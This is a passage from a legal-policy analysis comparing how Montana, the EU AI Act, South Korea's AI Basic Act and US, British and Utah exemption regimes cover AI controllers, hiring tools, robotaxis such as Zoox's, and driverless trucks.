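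The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI, and not on developers. It applies only if the system makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. Colorado's 2024 AI act uses the same term for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. If a Montana court gave it that meaning, a controller that opens valves would make no consequential decisions, and the duty would apply to almost nothing. A court might reject that reading because it defeats the section's purpose, but the text gives little guidance.

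Montana's Act also excludes cybersecurity software, narrow procedural tasks, and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content. The deployer writes the policy after it starts using the system. The Act sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't require the deployer to file the policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The deployer must consider a recognised risk framework. The Act lists "ISO/IEC 4200" as one, apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, but the error matters little because the Act accepts other recognised frameworks.

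As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. The legislature removed the shutdown requirement by amendment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

### Infrastructure as the harm to prevent

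Some rules for the most capable AI models mention infrastructure only to define the damage they aim to prevent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to guard against "critical harm", including mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The duty would have applied because of the model's size and cost, whether or not a power company used the model.

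Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This reporting rule uses the borrowed definition of critical infrastructure without the short list of sectors in point 2 of Annex III, so it can cover a hospital, a bank or a food distributor.

This approach avoids most disputes about sectors, because the developer must consider damage to any infrastructure within the definition. But it doesn't cover the ordinary controller in a waterworks, which may be a small program that no law on advanced models covers.

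### One controller in three places

Suppose a firm sells an AI controller that reads sensors, adjusts equipment and shuts it down when readings become dangerous. A drinking water plant uses it for chlorine dosing, a sewage plant uses it for pumps and tanks, and a hospital uses it to manage its mains electricity and backup generators.

| Site | EU AI Act, on the Commission's reading | Montana's law |
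|---|---|---|
| Drinking water plant | High-risk if the state has designated the operator | On the list |
| Sewage plant | High-risk if the state has designated the operator | On the list |
| Hospital power system | Not high-risk under point 2 | Not on the list, unless the generators count as an "electric generating facility" |

The water plant's controller fits one of the Commission's six safety functions, triggering a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. The table assumes that no separate device cuts off the chlorine supply. Such a device could change the controller's status, because the Commission takes independent backups into account. In Montana, the plant needs a risk policy only if setting a dose is a "consequential decision".

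The sewage controller could release untreated waste into a river, perhaps upstream of the drinking water plant. The Commission's reading gives the sewage controller the same status as the dosing controller. Its maker could argue in court that sewage isn't "supply", but that case would be harder to win if the plant discharges near a drinking water intake.

If the hospital's controller fails to start the generators during a power cut, patients could die. For the controller to be high-risk, the Commission requires its operator to be an electricity entity that the state has identified as critical. A state would normally designate a hospital as a healthcare provider, even though the hospital could argue that it is in the electricity sector because EU electricity law defines a producer as someone who generates electricity. The same controller is high-risk if a grid company that the state has designated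 uses it at the substation that feeds the hospital.

Other laws apply to drinking water systems, sewage plants and hospitals. EU rules limit what may be in drinking water and what a sewage plant may discharge. A designated hospital there must assess its risks within nine months of being told of its designation, adopt a resilience plan and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. In the US, a 2018 federal law requires drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their resilience, including the resilience of their automated systems. That law doesn't cover sewage plants, which need discharge permits. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must maintain emergency power.

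These laws bind the operators, and most of them concern results, such as clean water or working generators. A hospital that tests its generators every month might discover that the controller is unreliable, but it would probably not learn that the maker never trained the controller on the kind of voltage drop that precedes a real power cut. The AI Act's data duties are meant to prevent this kind of fault, but under point 2 they don't apply to the hospital's controller.

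### Why the lists are short

Overlap with other law can't fully explain which sectors the AI Act names. Legislators can justify leaving out banks by pointing to EU financial law, which already covers banks' operational risks. The EU's critical entities directive exempts designated banks from its resilience duties for that reason. But it also exempts designated operators of digital infrastructure, because the cybersecurity directive covers them, and the AI Act includes those operators anyway.

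Cost is another reason for the narrower list. If point 2 covered every sector in the directive, makers would have to decide whether thousands of ordinary systems in offices, warehouses and clinics are safety components. Public operators would pay for the paperwork through higher prices. This argument is strongest for sectors such as public administration, where few AI systems directly prevent physical harm, and weakest for hospitals.

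Letting member states designate critical operators keeps small operators outside the rules, and national authorities know better than EU institutions which waterworks is an island's only water supply. But the designation criteria apply to each operator separately, so they miss the shared risk when hundreds of village waterworks run the same controller.

### Operators that can't say they are critical

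An AI maker has to classify its system before selling it, which is difficult when the classification depends on an operator's critical status and the maker may not be able to check that status. States must notify operators within a month of designating them as critical, but the directive doesn't require states to publish the list. States give the Commission only the number of critical operators in each sector. Secrecy is useful because a public list would show saboteurs where an attack would do the most damage.

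An operator may also not know whether it will later be listed as critical. A waterworks that buys a controller in 2027 might be added in 2030, when the state reviews its list. The Act's transitional rule may then exempt the controller, because it was in use before December 2027. Water companies keep equipment for a long time, so the exemption could matter for many years. However, a municipal waterworks could lose it in August 2030, while a private one keeps it.

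The Commission answers that its reading doesn't require operators to reveal their status. Makers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and operators can demand compliance in their contracts without giving a reason. Operators without the status may make the same demand, so a maker can infer little from it.

A large supplier that sells to hundreds of utilities will probably build one compliant version, which would also protect customers outside point 2. A small firm might instead write in its instructions that critical operators must not use the product. If a designated waterworks used it anyway, Article 25 could transfer the maker's duties to the waterworks, which would then need to document training data it has never seen.

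Enforcement has a similar problem. The directive requires the authorities that designate operators to share the names with cybersecurity authorities, but does not require them to share the names with the authorities that enforce the AI Act, which the EU adopted later. Unless national law lets the AI Act authorities see the list, they may not be able to tell which controllers they are supposed to check.

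## South Korea's list of older statutes and its narrowing by guidance

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers health care and nuclear plants, both of which the EU's infrastructure list leaves out. It also covers medical devices, cars, loans and school exams. These areas all appear in one list, Article 2(4), which relies on older statutes to define most of its items. However, guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, removes most of what the list seems to cover.

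### The eleven items

An AI system is "high-impact AI" if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and people use it in one of the listed areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the statute behind each area. The last column of the table follows the summary of the ministry's January guideline in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University.

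| Item | Area in the Act | Older statute | What the guideline counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Energy supply | Energy Act | Fully automated electricity supply |
| (b) | Drinking water production | Drinking Water Management Act | Fully automated supply |
| (c) | Systems for providing health care | Framework Act on Health and Medical Services | Services in which medical staff can't actively intervene |
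| (d) | Medical devices, including digital ones | Medical Devices Act, Digital Medical Products Act | Class 4, the highest-risk devices |
| (e) | Nuclear materials and facilities | Act on Nuclear Facility Physical Protection and Radiological Emergencies | Certain facilities |
| (f) | Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | None | Certain uses |
| (g) | Judgments that strongly affect a person's rights or duties, such as hiring and loans | None | Fully automated hiring, and certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
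| (h) | Transport | Traffic Safety Act | Cars at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain facilities |
| (i) | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public | Act on the Operation of Public Institutions | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and costs |
| (j) | Assessment of pupils | Basic Education Act | Level tests, student records and exams |
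| (k) | Other areas set by presidential decree | None | None |

Eight items on the list cite a total of nine older statutes. They borrow a product category for medical devices, an activity for energy supply, and a class of bodies for public institutions.

The legislature wrote items (f) and (g) from scratch. Item (f) defines biometric information as physical and behavioural characteristics that can identify someone, such as a face or fingerprint. Item (g) contains no definitions and mentions hiring and loans only as examples, so its wording could also cover a landlord's screening of tenants.

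Item (k) is a catch-all clause, but the ministry has made little use of it. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that the ministry deliberately added no areas in the draft decree of September 2025, in effect freezing the list.

### Area first, then significance

To classify a system, a firm first checks whether people use it in a listed area, and then whether its likely effect on life, safety or fundamental rights is significant. According to *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a summary of the draft guideline by the Korean law firm BKL, the second step depends on how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI raises the risk to them. Firms may use numerical indicators but shouldn't rely on them alone. The draft also lets them weigh a system's benefits and social acceptability, which is odd for a test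 of scope because a useful system can still be dangerous.

The borrowed definitions matter only in the first step, where, for example, a drinking water plant either falls under the Drinking Water Management Act or doesn't. The second step is a judgement about risk, which gave the ministry room to narrow the list.

Article 33 requires firms to determine whether their own AI systems are high-impact before providing them. They may ask the minister, who can consult an expert committee, to confirm the result. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on the duties of firms that provide high-impact AI, explains that asking is optional and that a firm that considers its system high-impact can start complying. Article 33 doesn't require a firm to tell anyone if it decides its system is not high-impact. The ministry would probably learn of a mistake only through a complaint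 or its own investigation.

The penalties are light. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry can order a firm that neglects its safety duties to correct the problem or suspend the activity, and can fine it for disobeying. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry also announced a one-year grace period, during which it will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

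### How the guideline narrowed the list

On 22 January, the ministry released its guideline for identifying high-impact AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records that a revised version followed a week later. Park's summary covers the original version.

The most common condition for coverage is full automation, which applies to electricity, drinking water, hiring and many public services. The limits for cars, ships and aircraft have much the same effect. AI that sets the chlorine dose in a waterworks would therefore not be covered if staff have to approve each change. The Act refers to energy in general, but the guideline, as Park summarizes it, mentions only electricity, which would leave out gas and heating.

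For medical devices, the ministry used a risk class instead. The mole software that is high-risk in the EU would probably be outside the Korean rules, because it advises a doctor and is unlikely to be in the top class. Device law determines both what counts as a device and which class it belongs to, so, as in the EU, moving a device to a lower class for other reasons could also take it out of the AI rules.

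The conditions for loans, trains and pupil assessment are more lenient, or at least don't require full automation. A loan review can count even if a loan officer makes the final decision, as long as the AI significantly affects it. Hiring is in the same item of the Act as loan reviews, and the legislature gave no sign that it wanted to treat them differently.

On 21 January, the day before the Act took effect, the ministry said that few uses other than cars at Level 4 or above currently qualified, and that the rules were aimed at future risks. This seems inconsistent with the entries for exams and loan reviews, since lenders already use AI to assess borrowers. Whether it is inconsistent depends largely on which "certain" loan reviews the ministry means.

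The ministry, not the legislature, deliberately made these exclusions. Most of them have little to do with borrowed definitions, because the older statutes on water and energy don't distinguish between machine and human control. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the ministry's guidance as interpretive and not legally binding, so a court could read Article 2(4) more broadly. But firms that benefit from the narrow reading have no reason to challenge it, and complaints to the ministry go to the same body that wrote it.

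### Products excused through their own laws

A firm whose system passes both steps may still avoid some of the duties. Article 34 requires firms to have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, to put people in charge of oversight, and to keep records. Under Article 34(3), a firm that has taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having met these duties, and the presidential decree lists the cases where this applies.

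According to Park, the decree's list covers digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Their makers are excused from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the relevant sector laws. Park mentions no similar relief for trains or aircraft.

Self-driving cars are therefore both the ministry's main example of high-impact AI and one of the products that sector law can excuse. A class 4 AI device is probably in the same position, because it will usually count as a digital medical product.

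The arrangement resembles the EU's Article 2(13) more than its Section B, because the product stays in the high-impact category and the relief depends on compliance with the other law. The relief covers only Article 34, so a carmaker must still tell users that the car runs on high-impact AI and try to assess the car's effect on fundamental rights before offering it.

How much protection this removes depends on the sector law. Nuclear regulators already require risk plans, human supervision and records, so a second set of these requirements would add little. Older rules are less likely to require an explanation of the AI's main decision criteria or an overview of its training data.

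The decree also treats a firm that resells or builds on someone else's system as having met the duties on risk, explanation and user protection if the developer has met them, unless the firm has significantly changed what the system does. A firm that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact product has made such a change, and the ministry treats it as the developer. Min objects that counting the developer's compliance as the firm's own leaves most businesses that use AI, but don't build it, without significant responsibility.

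### A hiring tool with a human reviewer

A software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A retailer with 400 applicants for ten jobs buys it. One of the retailer's recruiters reads the top-ranked applications and chooses whom to interview.

The tool passes the first step because item (g) names hiring. There is a good case that it also passes the second step as the Act words it, because a job matters a great deal to most applicants and a flaw in the ranking could shut out the same kind of person at every company that uses the tool. The EU classifies software for screening job applicants as high-risk.

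The tool doesn't meet the guideline's condition that hiring be fully automated, because a recruiter makes the choice. The vendor can therefore conclude, without asking the ministry, that the tool isn't high-impact, and none of the Article 34 duties then apply. If the tool uses generative AI, the vendor still has to give notice of that, but the notice goes to the retailer.

The recruiter may have read only 30 of the 400 files. An applicant ranked 300th could argue that the software alone decided her case, since nobody looked at her application. The vendor would answer that a person could have opened any file. Human review is a good reason for lighter rules when the reviewer can catch mistakes, but it does little for applicants whose files the reviewer never opens.

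Korea's privacy law has the same limit. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. But Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024), a law firm's note on the rules, explains that the right covers only decisions by fully automated systems. Because a recruiter is involved, the tool falls outside both laws' rules on AI decisions. The rest of the privacy law still governs how the retailer handles applications, and Min considers that law the only one with enough force to oversee AI in Korea. Laws against discrimination in recruitment also bind the retailer.

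### Duties owed to the hiring company

If the retailer removed the recruiter and let the software choose, the tool would become high-impact AI, but the applicant would gain little. Most of the Act's duties protect "users", who receive an AI product or service, rather than "affected persons", whose life, safety or fundamental rights it significantly affects.

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", who either develop AI or use it to provide AI products and services. The ministry counts the developer and any reseller as operators, the retailer as a user, and the applicant as only an affected person. Many readers had expected companies like the retailer, which the EU calls deployers, to fall into the second group of operators. Under the ministry's reading, the developer must have a plan to protect the retailer, which chose the tool and decides how to use it, while the retailer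 has no duties under the Act.

Park points out that the law likewise protects hospitals instead of patients, and railway companies instead of passengers. The ministry's guideline on duties also asks operators to try to compensate users after an incident, although the retailer could already sue the vendor for breach of contract.

The applicant still has some protection. Operators must make an effort to assess a high-impact system's effect on people's fundamental rights, though they face no penalty if they don't. According to DLA Piper, the Act also gives affected people a right to ask for an explanation where that is technically and reasonably feasible. Park doesn't count this right among the regulations that protect them, perhaps because it is one of the Act's general principles and carries no fine.

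The ministry's guideline on duties adds to the confusion. It recommends that operators consider affected persons when the people directly affected aren't the users, even though Article 34 mentions only users. It also provides for people to object to the AI's decision and have a human expert review it, which makes more sense for a job applicant than for a retailer. Its appendix includes a completed sample form for hiring, an area that the ministry's other guideline had mostly removed.

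Park thinks a court should reject the ministry's reading of "operator", because a company that only resells AI doesn't "use" it in the ordinary sense and because the legislature modelled the Act on the EU's. If a court agreed, the retailer would have duties. But the Act would still describe many of them as duties to users, so either a court would also have to read "user" loosely or the legislature would have to change the word.

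### The ministry's reasons and its critics

The ministry wanted to avoid duplicating sector law and burdening every industry that uses AI, an approach it described as "minimum necessary regulation". Startups had complained that they were unprepared, and in April 2025 a member of the National Assembly proposed a bill to delay the Act by three years, but it failed to win support in committee. The ministry narrowed the Act through the decree and guidelines rather than seeking an amendment.

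Narrowing the list by guidance has some practical advantages. The ministry can revise a guideline in days, as it did in January, while an amendment needs a vote. If fully automated hiring spreads, the ministry can cover it without an amendment to the Act. But the ministry can remove an area as quickly as it can restore one, and the legislature doesn't vote on either change.

Civil society groups wanted a stricter law from the start. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, campaigned for EU-style rules and for bans on certain uses of AI, which the Act doesn't contain. The day after the Act took effect, they issued a statement whose title accused it of turning "a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights".

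The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, took a similar position. In 2023 it helped stall an earlier bill by recommending that the National Assembly delete a clause that would have allowed new AI first and regulated it later. The Assembly eventually dropped the clause. In September 2025 the commission objected to postponing the Act, and in December it asked the ministry to strengthen the draft decree's protection of human dignity.

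Park also wants the law to protect affected people, but for different reasons and with a different remedy. He faults the Act more for its design than for being too weak. He says its approach to AI comes from the part of the ministry that regulates telecoms, where protecting customers from a powerful network operator makes sense. AI developers usually lack such power over the companies that buy from them. "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect," he writes, and he compares the Act with environmental law, which protects everyone near a hazard, not just the product's buyer.

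Park would move the impact assessment to the organisations that use AI, perhaps starting with public bodies, and leave most duties that arise after a system is in use to sector law. He would also explicitly exclude developers of general-purpose models. These changes would not necessarily widen the Act. A job applicant might have a clearer claim to protection, but the Act still wouldn't cover most hiring tools.

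Park is also a participant in the dispute. He advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021, and he works with the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that has since asked for changes.

### Amendments

The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) is the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. According to Park, Item 34 states that the Act's regulatory provisions lack clarity, fairness and enforceability. The committee considered asking for a delay to the Act but settled for amendments after its start date. It told the ministry to change the protected person from "user" to "affected person" and to divide the duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. It also asked for new guidance that excludes general-purpose models from the high-impact category. The ministry has formed a task force to draft the amendments.

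The legal changes that DLA Piper describes are more modest. An amendment promulgated in January 2026 renamed the committee, defined training data and required impact assessments to take better account of vulnerable groups. On 20 July 2026 the government amended the decree to fill in the details. According to DLA Piper, the amended Act still requires firms to notify users and lists the same kinds of high-impact areas.

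A separate law, the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration, will give more protection to people who deal with the state. From 28 February 2027, it will require public bodies to assess the impact of the AI they use. This duty falls on the organisation using the system, as Park recommends, but doesn't extend to private employers such as the retailer.

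## Exemption and waiver powers

South Korea's decree excuses whole groups of products from some duties if their makers follow another law. A regulator can also excuse individual applicants through exemptions and waivers. An exemption lets an applicant depart from a rule, usually with conditions and a time limit, and a waiver is a short-term exemption. The applicant has to make a case for either, whereas the FDA's enforcement discretion covers anyone whose product fits the agency's description.

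Exemption and waiver powers matter most for rules written with a human in mind. Such a rule can keep a safe machine off the road because the machine lacks a part or a person that the rule's drafters assumed would be there. In 2025 and 2026, two American agencies had to deal with a taxi without a steering wheel and trucks with nobody aboard to set out warning triangles.

### What an applicant has to show

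NHTSA regulates manufacturers, while its sister agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), regulates the companies that run trucks. Each can grant relief in more than one way.

| Power | Longest term | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA temporary exemption | Two years, or three for a maker in financial hardship | One of four grounds, plus the public interest |
| NHTSA demonstration exemption | At the agency's discretion | The vehicle serves research, demonstrations or similar purposes |
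| FMCSA exemption | Five years, renewable | Safety is likely to equal or exceed what the rule achieves |
| FMCSA waiver | Three months | The same, without public comment beforehand |

To get a temporary exemption, a maker files a petition, which NHTSA publishes for comment. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that the agency must then find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the vehicle safety act, and that at least one of four statutory grounds applies. The grounds are financial hardship, field-testing a new safety feature, selling a low-emission vehicle, and selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Except in hardship cases, a maker can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months. This cap fits the exemption's purpose, which NHTSA describes as "primarily to test new technologies".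 The agency can impose conditions about AI through its power to attach the terms it considers appropriate. The exemption expires on a set date unless renewed, and the agency can end it sooner.

FMCSA applies the same test to waivers and exemptions. An applicant for an exemption must analyse its safety effects and describe the precautions it would take. The agency publishes the application, takes comments and gives reasons for its decision. A rejected applicant can reapply after addressing those reasons.

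Both agencies measure safety against what the existing rules achieve. If those rules set no requirements for driving software, a vehicle can meet that standard without any proof that its software drives well, and NHTSA can't demand more.

### Zoox and the missing steering wheel

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals and runs the fleet itself. Zoox at first certified that the taxi met the federal standards. On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into the basis for that claim. The agency inspected two of the taxis and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations.

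Older standards can lead to disputes over whether a product needs an exemption. A rule requiring mirrors, for example, exists to give the driver a view to the rear. The maker of a car with no driver's seat can argue that the rule doesn't apply, while the regulator can argue that the car lacks a required part. If the maker is right, the car is lawful without an exemption, so the regulator can't impose conditions through one.

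Zoox and NHTSA settled without a ruling on whether the company could certify its taxis as compliant with federal standards. In June 2025 Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption, under a programme that had covered only imported vehicles until NHTSA opened it to domestic makers that year. Zoox defended its certification in the request but acknowledged that the agency disagreed. NHTSA granted the exemption that August for a list of named vehicles only, relying on Zoox's statement that remote assistants would monitor them. It also required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the taxis comply with federal standards, and it closed its investigation. Because there was no ruling, another maker with a similar design could still certify it and wait for NHTSA to object.

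A demonstration exemption doesn't cover an ordinary commercial business, so Zoox also petitioned for a temporary exemption. The public had until 10 April 2026 to comment on the petition and on possible terms, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). NHTSA (2026) granted it from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The grant sets aside parts of eight standards:

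- windscreen defrosting (No. 103) and windscreen wiping (No. 104)
- lamps and reflectors (No. 108)
- rear visibility (No. 111)
- brakes (No. 135)
- window glass (No. 205)
- protection of people who strike the interior (No. 201) and crash protection (No. 208)

Wipers, defrosters and mirrors mainly help a driver see the road, and the brake standard is written for brakes worked by a foot pedal. The last three standards on the list mostly concern people inside the vehicle, so the exemption covers more than the missing controls.

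NHTSA relied on the fourth ground, finding that compliance would stop Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The comparison is between whole vehicles, so a maker can offset a weakness in one part with a strength in another.

Zoox's exemption allows up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox can't sell any of them to the public, according to Carrier Management (2026). A separate rule that NHTSA issued in July lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles built before the grant, which it could not do before.

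Baker Donelson and Carrier Management list the main conditions:

- Trained remote assistants, all of them in the United States, must be available at all times.
- The taxis may not run in bad weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- Each month it must report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and moments when the driving system disengages.
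- After an incident it must hand over crash data, video and police reports within set times.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

Most of the conditions on Zoox's exemption concern how the software drives, which NHTSA has no standard for, rather than wipers. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management that the taxi's systems exceed the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wants to make sure the driving system "will operate appropriately". In effect, the agency made its safety finding about the car and used the conditions to supervise the software. A court might question whether an exemption from a wiper rule can carry terms about lane departures. But the statute's wording on terms is broad, and Zoox has little reason to sue over conditions it must accept to operate.

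Separate from the grant, NHTSA issues "operational authorizations" that set where and how the taxis may run. A firm can start business under a narrow authorization and ask for a broader one as its technology matures, and the agency can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. State law also applies. When NHTSA announced the grant, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

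### Warning triangles for trucks with nobody on board

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six flares at fixed distances in front and behind. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must move them so that approaching traffic can see them in time. A driverless truck can switch on its lights, but it has no driver to set out the triangles or flares.

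Waymo, which was then developing trucks as well as taxis, and Aurora, a driverless truck company, asked FMCSA to accept flashing amber beacons on the truck's cab instead. They applied on behalf of every company running Level 4 trucks and asked to use any arrangement "of similar effectiveness". FMCSA refused in December 2024, and its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the shortcomings it found in the two studies the companies submitted.

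In the first study, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove past a parked truck on a test track in Virginia. They generally preferred the beacons, but of those who said which device was better at signalling a stopped truck, eight in ten chose the triangles. When the truck was parked after a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers in the triangle group noticed and recognised it, compared with nine of the 12 in the beacon group. FMCSA called the difference significant, but the numbers are too small to support that. If three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck whatever it displayed, all three would fall in the beacon group by chance about one time in nine. But the applicants had to show that beacons were at least as good, and a study this small couldn't show that either.

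The second study, by Aurora, recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck parked beside a Texas interstate. Slightly more of them reacted to beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and light. The beacons ran for about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a parked truck with no warning device, so the vehicles might have been reacting to the truck itself.

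FMCSA had two further objections relevant to automation. First, people had switched on the lights in both studies, so the studies did not show that a truck driving itself would stop and signal correctly. Second, a beacon sits at the front of the truck, ahead of the trailer, while a triangle stands well behind the truck. The beacon therefore has to be visible from farther away to give the same warning, which is hardest on a curve.

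Aurora challenged the refusal in court, and under a new administration FMCSA granted it a waiver. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) set a three-month term from 10 October 2025 and provided for renewal unless Aurora broke the terms or the agency found a safety deficiency. Other companies could use the waiver after notifying FMCSA, and Kodiak Robotics did. Aurora planned to drop its lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025).

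FMCSA kept renewing the relief, and its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) extended it to 9 October 2026. Congress had described waivers as a tool for unique events. A year of consecutive waivers for routine freight stretches that description, and the public had no formal chance to comment during the first half of that year.

In April 2026, FMCSA published Aurora's application for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) reports that 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles in the first three months of the waiver, and that their beacons flashed for almost ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving a truck stopped with its beacons on. It also resubmitted the two studies from 2022.

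The new record addresses one of the earlier objections fairly well, because the trucks were running with the automated system in real traffic and the lights came on as expected. It is much weaker evidence about visibility. It covers ten hours, about nine times as much as Aurora's study, but trucks with even a poor warning light would probably go ten hours without a crash, and the published summary doesn't compare the beacons with anything else.

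FMCSA nevertheless granted the exemption, from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, reports that the agency relied on the earlier studies and test data together with stricter conditions. The beacons must flash forwards and backwards from specified points on the cab, meet brightness limits and have backup power. They must come on within five minutes, half the time a human driver gets. A truck using the exemption may not carry passengers or hazardous materials and must stay within its validated operating area. Operators must report every year and within five days of certain accidents.

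These terms address the 2024 complaint that the companies had described the device too loosely. Any company with equivalent trucks can still use the exemption if it notifies FMCSA and shows that it meets the conditions, although the agency said in 2024 that it rarely grants industry-wide exemptions. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that driverless truck firms welcomed the decision. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, objected that the evidence covered too few weather, light, traffic and road conditions. Other groups worried about hills, curves and trailers that hide the lights.

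### Passenger permits in Britain and AI agreements in Utah

British taxi law depends heavily on licensing drivers, and a self-driving car has no driver to license. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by letting ministers grant firms permits for automated passenger services, which carry passengers in vehicles designed to travel autonomously or being trialled with that aim. The law on taxis, private hire vehicles and buses doesn't apply to a service operating under a permit. Each permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the period, which can't exceed five years, and may add other conditions. Ministers need the consent of the local licensing authority to permit a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car.

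Setting aside taxi law also removes some protections for passengers. For example, a taxi driver may have to help a wheelchair user on board, which a car without a driver can't do. The Act therefore requires ministers to consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, and requires permit holders to publish reports on what they do for these passengers. Reporting is a weaker duty than helping passengers board, but regulators may learn from the reports what a later rule should require.

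A 2024 Utah law applies the idea to AI in general. It created a state office that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with firms testing AI products. These agreements can offer lower fines, time to correct a violation before any penalty, or terms written for the particular product. They usually last a year and can be extended once. The office looks for likely consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks, a looser test than requiring equal safety.

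In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. As announced, it covered patients already taking medicines for chronic conditions and excluded controlled substances, and doctors were to review the first renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone. The agreement can relax only Utah's own rules, so if the FDA considers the software a medical device, Doctronic must still comply with federal device law.

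### Where a regulator's bargaining power comes from

Each of these arrangements is a bargain in which the firm is excused from a rule that doesn't fit, and the regulator can impose conditions it might otherwise have had no power to impose. How much the regulator can ask for depends on how much the older law forbids. Issuing prescriptions without a licence is illegal, so Utah could set terms for almost everything Doctronic's software does. British law forbids running a taxi service without licences, so ministers are in a similar position whatever the car looks like.

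American vehicle law forbids much less. A maker may sell any vehicle that meets the equipment standards, and no standard covers driving. Waymo's current taxis have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need the approval that Zoox needed, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* points out. Neither company's taxis have a human driver. Crash reporting and recalls apply to both companies, and Zoox had recently recalled software over how its taxis handle heavy smoke. But only Zoox has to file monthly reports on lane departures, keep young children from riding alone and be ready to stop its fleet on the agency's order.

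The extra federal supervision therefore depends on whether a car has a steering wheel, which does not indicate how well the car drives itself. If Waymo removed the steering wheels from its taxis, it would need an exemption and would probably face similar terms. A firm that found those terms too burdensome could avoid them by installing a steering wheel, even if nobody used it.

Exemptions are even less useful where no rule applies. A pavement robot outside the definition of a motor vehicle has no federal standard to be exempted from. Similarly, the smart lock that falls outside the EU's high-risk category because its maker can assess its safety alone has no high-risk requirements to be exempted from. Its maker already has the freedom an exemption would give, so a regulator cannot offer one in return for a duty to test the software.

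The conditions Cruz describes for Aurora's exemption cover the lights, the cargo, the operating area and reporting. They do not test whether the truck changes lanes safely, because Aurora asked only to be excused from rules about warning devices.

### Learning by exception

The best argument for exemptions is that regulators don't yet know what a good rule for driving software would contain. NHTSA has said it wants the reports from exempt vehicles partly to help it write a national standard, according to Baker Donelson. Closely monitoring a few thousand taxis is a less risky way to learn than imposing a premature standard on every car, because the agency can stop the taxis if something goes wrong, whereas a bad standard takes years to replace. Morrison said NHTSA could "pull the exemption" over major safety issues.

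How much NHTSA learns depends on which companies take part. Its monthly data will come from Zoox's unusual taxi, running in good weather in a few cities, while the larger Waymo fleet is not part of the arrangement. A standard based on Zoox's reports might fit other designs badly.

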